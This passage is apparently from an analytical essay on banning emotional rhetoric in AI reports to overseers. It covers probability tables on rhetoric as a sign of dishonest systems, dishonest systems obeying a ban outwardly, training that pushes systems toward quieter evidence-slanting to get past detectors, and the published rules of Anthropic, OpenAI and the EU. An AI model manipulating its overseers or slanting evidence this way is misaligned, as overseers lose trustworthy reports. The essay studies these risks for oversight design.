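| Situation | Honest systems use rhetoric | Dishonest systems use rhetoric | Chance of dishonesty if rhetoric appears | Chance of dishonesty if it doesn't |
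|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 80% of exchanges | 90% of exchanges | 53% | 33% |
| Ban that dishonest systems often break | 2% | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Ban that dishonest systems obey outwardly | 2% | 2% | 50% | 50% |

The 53% can be worked out from a hypothetical 100 exchanges with honest systems and 100 with dishonest ones. Rhetoric appears in 80 of the honest exchanges and 90 of the dishonest ones, so 90 of the 170 exchanges containing rhetoric, or 53%, involve dishonest systems. With a ban that dishonest systems often break, rhetoric appears in 2 honest exchanges and 40 dishonest ones, so the share is 40 of 42, or 95%.

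Most of this improvement comes from the honest systems. If they gave up rhetoric and the dishonest ones didn't change, seeing rhetoric would raise the chance that a system is dishonest to 98%. Announcing a ban would therefore achieve little unless developers also trained honest systems to follow it and measured how often they broke it.

The last column shows that plain language is slightly weaker evidence of honesty with the ban than without it, because 60% of the dishonest exchanges are now plain too. The ban could therefore encourage overseers to mistake plain prose for a sign of honesty.

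Assuming even odds of dishonesty is also pessimistic. If only 1 system in 100 is dishonest, seeing rhetoric under the ban raises the chance of dishonesty to about 17%, so roughly five out of six alarms would involve honest systems. A single breach would therefore justify little more than a closer look. Repeated breaches would be stronger evidence, because over ten exchanges a dishonest system would break the ban four times on average, while an honest one would usually not break it at all.

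The table's last row shows that the benefit vanishes if dishonest systems comply outwardly, which they would have an obvious reason to do. Some might struggle to comply, because a system with no good evidence for its claim may have little to offer except rhetoric. But it could also invent figures or select facts misleadingly, and the persuasion experiments found that apparent evidence usually works better than emotion. The warning sign would probably be better at catching systems that had picked up a persuasive habit in training than systems that were planning to deceive.

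### Objections and replies

A ban on stories might cause overseers to ignore warnings that are true but hard to believe. Suppose 10 of every 100 warnings the hospital receives are true. The officer acts on 5 true warnings and 9 false ones when the reports are plain, and on 9 true warnings and 45 false ones when they include stories. With stories, the officer catches 4 more real problems but orders 36 more needless suspensions. Stories are worth including if missing a real problem does more than nine times as much harm as a needless suspension, which could easily be true when patients are dying.

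The hospital could get the same result without the stories by deciding in advance to act on weaker evidence when lives are at risk. It would then control the trade-off and could change its policy if false alarms became too disruptive. It could also require a second person to read any serious warning within a day, so that fewer reports are neglected, without making anyone more credulous. These replies work less well for a warning so strange that no procedure covers it, especially if there is no time to check. A ban does real harm in those cases, and its supporters have to argue that this harm is smaller than the harm from letting systems decide when an emergency justifies an emotional appeal.

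In debate, a ban could bind only the honest side. If better evidence is worth one point and rhetoric two, as in the earlier figures, the honest debater wins 73% of the time when both debaters use rhetoric or neither does, but only 27% when the dishonest debater alone uses it. A ban that relies on each debater's good character would therefore be worse than no ban.

The debate procedure should enforce the rule, for instance by having another model rewrite both sides' speeches in plain language before the judge reads them. With these figures, the honest debater would win most debates only if the rewriting removed the dishonest debater's rhetoric more than half the time. Removing it only half the time would be much worse than letting both sides use rhetoric. The rewriting model would also need testing, since it could remove evidence along with the rhetoric.

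This answer works only in a formal debate. Elsewhere, a health assistant that follows a strict ban may be competing with tobacco advertising or with AI systems that follow no such rule, and nobody rewrites the advertising or those systems' output. Judging by the earlier persuasion experiments, the ban would probably make the assistant only a little less effective at changing beliefs, where facts work well, but would hinder it more in getting people to act.

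Penalising rhetoric that a detector can recognise may also teach systems to use subtler forms. Suppose a judge gives a misleading report 50 points if it is plain, 75 if it is openly emotional and 70 if it quietly slants the evidence. Without a penalty, training favours the emotional version. If the developer deducts 30 points for open emotion, training favours the slanted version, which is much harder to notice. Williams and colleagues saw a similar effect when filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

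Developers can reduce this risk by using the detector to choose reports for investigation and keeping its results out of the reward. They can also penalise wrong answers that judges find convincing, whatever their style. This penalty also covers quiet slanting, but it requires questions with known answers. Training on such questions would probably carry over least well to moral and philosophical questions, where even experts have no agreed way of telling a correct argument from a merely persuasive one.

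Finally, plain numbers may leave people less concerned than the facts warrant. Twelve patients in 4,000 is 0.3%, which may sound negligible to someone who would be horrified to meet any of the 12. On this view, the story corrects the officer's underreaction, and a ban would prevent that correction. Defenders of this view can add that a system has to choose some format, and its choice will influence the reader, just as the surgeon has to choose a frame.

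The hospital can settle the choice of format by requiring one template for all reports. A good template would also reduce the problem with numbers. "One patient a month" describes the same rate as 0.3% and is easier to grasp, and a short table could give the injury, treatment and outcome for each of the 12. The story is a poor correction because it would be just as moving if the error had harmed only the bus driver, or if it had harmed 1,200 people. But it does convey what kidney failure is like, which a table may not, so a rule could allow the system to tell the story when an officer asks for it.

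### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU require

None of the main published rules bans emotional appeals outright. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to change people's beliefs and actions only by legitimate means, such as sharing evidence, giving demonstrations, making well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotion or self-interest in ways that are "accurate and relevant". They rule out exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases, and using bribes or other appeals to self-interest to convince people that something is true. They also rule out creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements, so presenting the bus driver as typical when he wasn't would break the rules even though his story is accurate.

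For unclear cases, they suggest a rough test: it is a warning sign of manipulation if the model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset on finding out. Suppose the reviewer told the officer that it had included one patient's story because figures alone tend to get little attention. Most officers wouldn't mind, but they would if it said it had picked the worst of the 12 because such reports get better ratings. The test gives sensible answers here, but it depends on the system describing its own reasons correctly, and the system may have no such description of a habit it learned from ratings.

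These standards are among the honesty properties that govern Claude's sincere assertions. They don't apply to performative ones, such as a persuasive essay a user requested. An AI debater defending an assigned answer is arguably making performative assertions too. If so, this part of the constitution may not restrict the debater's appeals to the judge, and the people running the debate would need to set their own rule.

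The constitution addresses speech to overseers separately. Its list of safe behaviours includes not deceiving or manipulating the "principal hierarchy", which consists of Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. Claude may influence them only through legitimate means. The same standard applies to everyone else, and the constitution adds no restriction on emotion when Claude addresses overseers. Manipulating an overseer is still a more serious breach, because Askell and colleagues generally rank safety above other ethical considerations when the two conflict.

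The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, prohibits the assistant from steering users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own" (OpenAI, 2025). Steering can include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selective emphasis. The stated reason is that forming opinions is a core part of human autonomy and personal identity. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's about whose purpose the influence serves and less specific about emotion. Because the officer asked the reviewer to look for safety problems, the reviewer might not count as pursuing its own agenda if it tells the bus driver's story.

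Most persuasion on request is allowed. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the assistant to change their mind, declining to try is a violation. In another example, a business tells the assistant to use empathetic language when refusing refunds and to keep that instruction secret. The approved response keeps the secret, so OpenAI tolerates some hidden use of emotional tone. Under the same version, the assistant should give users a legible account of its actions' side effects and offer a more detailed audit trail on request. This nearly requires auditable argument, but only about what the assistant has done.

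A new version of the Model Spec followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including honesty and transparency, and human agency. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Objectivity remains a strong default. *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026) reports that users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because the user seems likely to prefer it.

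Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an earlier version and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The "red lines", OpenAI's highest-level commitments, are unchanged. In the 2025 text, they include not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. The main addition for oversight is a section that requires the model to accept correction, support oversight, make its actions legible, and report signs that it is misaligned or that oversight has failed. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) adds that the model must not evade monitoring or shutdown, and notes that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

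This section gives overseers something that ordinary users don't get, but it is about actions, so the reviewer could make everything it did legible and still tell the bus driver's story. Mowshowitz mentions no separate rule on emotional appeals in his account of the section. He also quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The same passage applies this approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. This suggests that overseers get the same protection from paternalism as everyone else, but no stricter standard for persuasion.

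The EU's AI Act instead uses a threshold based on harm. In *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) discuss a draft of Article 5(1)(a) that banned AI systems that used subliminal techniques to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. The European Commission's hypothetical example was an inaudible sound in a lorry's cab that kept the driver on the road for longer than was safe. If "subliminal" covered only things people can't perceive, the ban would miss most of the influence that critics worry about. Bermúdez and colleagues mention clearly readable messages from Uber that told drivers who were about to stop work how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target.

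The version that the EU adopted in 2024 also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but it sets narrower conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and the harm must be significant. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish such techniques from lawful persuasion, which can appeal to emotion as well as reason if it is transparent and gives accurate information.

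The bus driver's story would almost certainly be legal under the Act. The officer knows it is there, and it doesn't obviously prevent an informed decision. Article 5(1)(a) sets no special standard for speech to people who supervise AI systems, and its harm threshold fits oversight poorly. If emotional reports led the officer to overrate the reviewer, oversight would have started to fail long before anyone could show significant harm to a particular person. The law also applies to those who supply or use AI systems, so it can't guide a system's choice of words the way a developer's training rules can.

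### What the oversight argument supports by itself

The oversight argument is a reason to keep the bus driver's story out of the report, because the officer's rating will affect training, but not out of a letter to patients if nobody rates the letter. By itself, the argument supports either the overseer-only ban or the version of the sufficiency rule in which the officer records a decision and a rating before seeing the story. Either would remove the reward for storytelling. The overseer-only ban is easier to enforce, while the sufficiency rule lets the officer see the story, which may help in judging how serious the harm was.

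The accurate-and-relevant rule isn't enough for reports that affect training. A system could follow it perfectly and still get higher ratings for the reports with stories, so training would continue to favour whichever stories the rule allowed. The rule may still be right for other conversations, where a strict ban would interfere with some ordinary kindness. In one of Askell and colleagues' examples, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things clearer and that the person's grief shows how much they cared. This is honest, but a strict ban might forbid it because Claude chooses what to emphasise partly to ease the person's guilt.

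Supporters of the strict ban need a further premise about autonomy, something like the claim that changing a person's belief by non-rational means wrongs that person even if the belief is true, the person benefits and no overseer's verdict is affected. The published appeals to autonomy are weaker. OpenAI's 2025 rule is about a model with its own agenda. Askell and colleagues worry that a model talking to huge numbers of people could make their views more alike or leave them too dependent on AI, but they consider accurate and relevant emotional appeals compatible with respect for people's reason. Bermúdez and colleagues treat as uncontroversial only the weaker claim that influence is less of a problem when it doesn't threaten autonomy.

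Someone could still hold the stronger premise, perhaps because AI systems will soon be so persuasive that people need a wide margin of safety. But they would have to say which emotional appeals are non-rational, and philosophers still disagree about where manipulation begins. If a fitting emotion can be a response to reasons, respect for autonomy allows the story in the letter to patients, as long as it isn't told in a way that makes the risk seem larger than it is.

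The oversight argument can also support a strict ban without a premise about autonomy. Developers sometimes train on ratings from ordinary users, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that flattered people. Any user who can press a thumbs-up button is then a judge, so a ban that applies only with overseers covers most conversations. A system may also be unable to tell which conversations will be used to judge it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, which would be hard to combine with a rule that depends on who is reading.

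Habits might also spread between settings. If narrow training often has broad effects, as Askell and colleagues believe, a model that learns to tell moving stories to the public may also tell them to evaluators. Developers could limit the first problem by keeping users' ratings out of training. They could test for the second by training one copy of a model under the overseer-only ban and another under the strict ban, then counting the emotional appeals in each copy's reports to evaluators. If the counts were about the same, the case for the strict ban would still depend on the premise about autonomy. If the copy under the overseer-only ban used many more, oversight would itself be a reason to extend the ban well beyond overseers.
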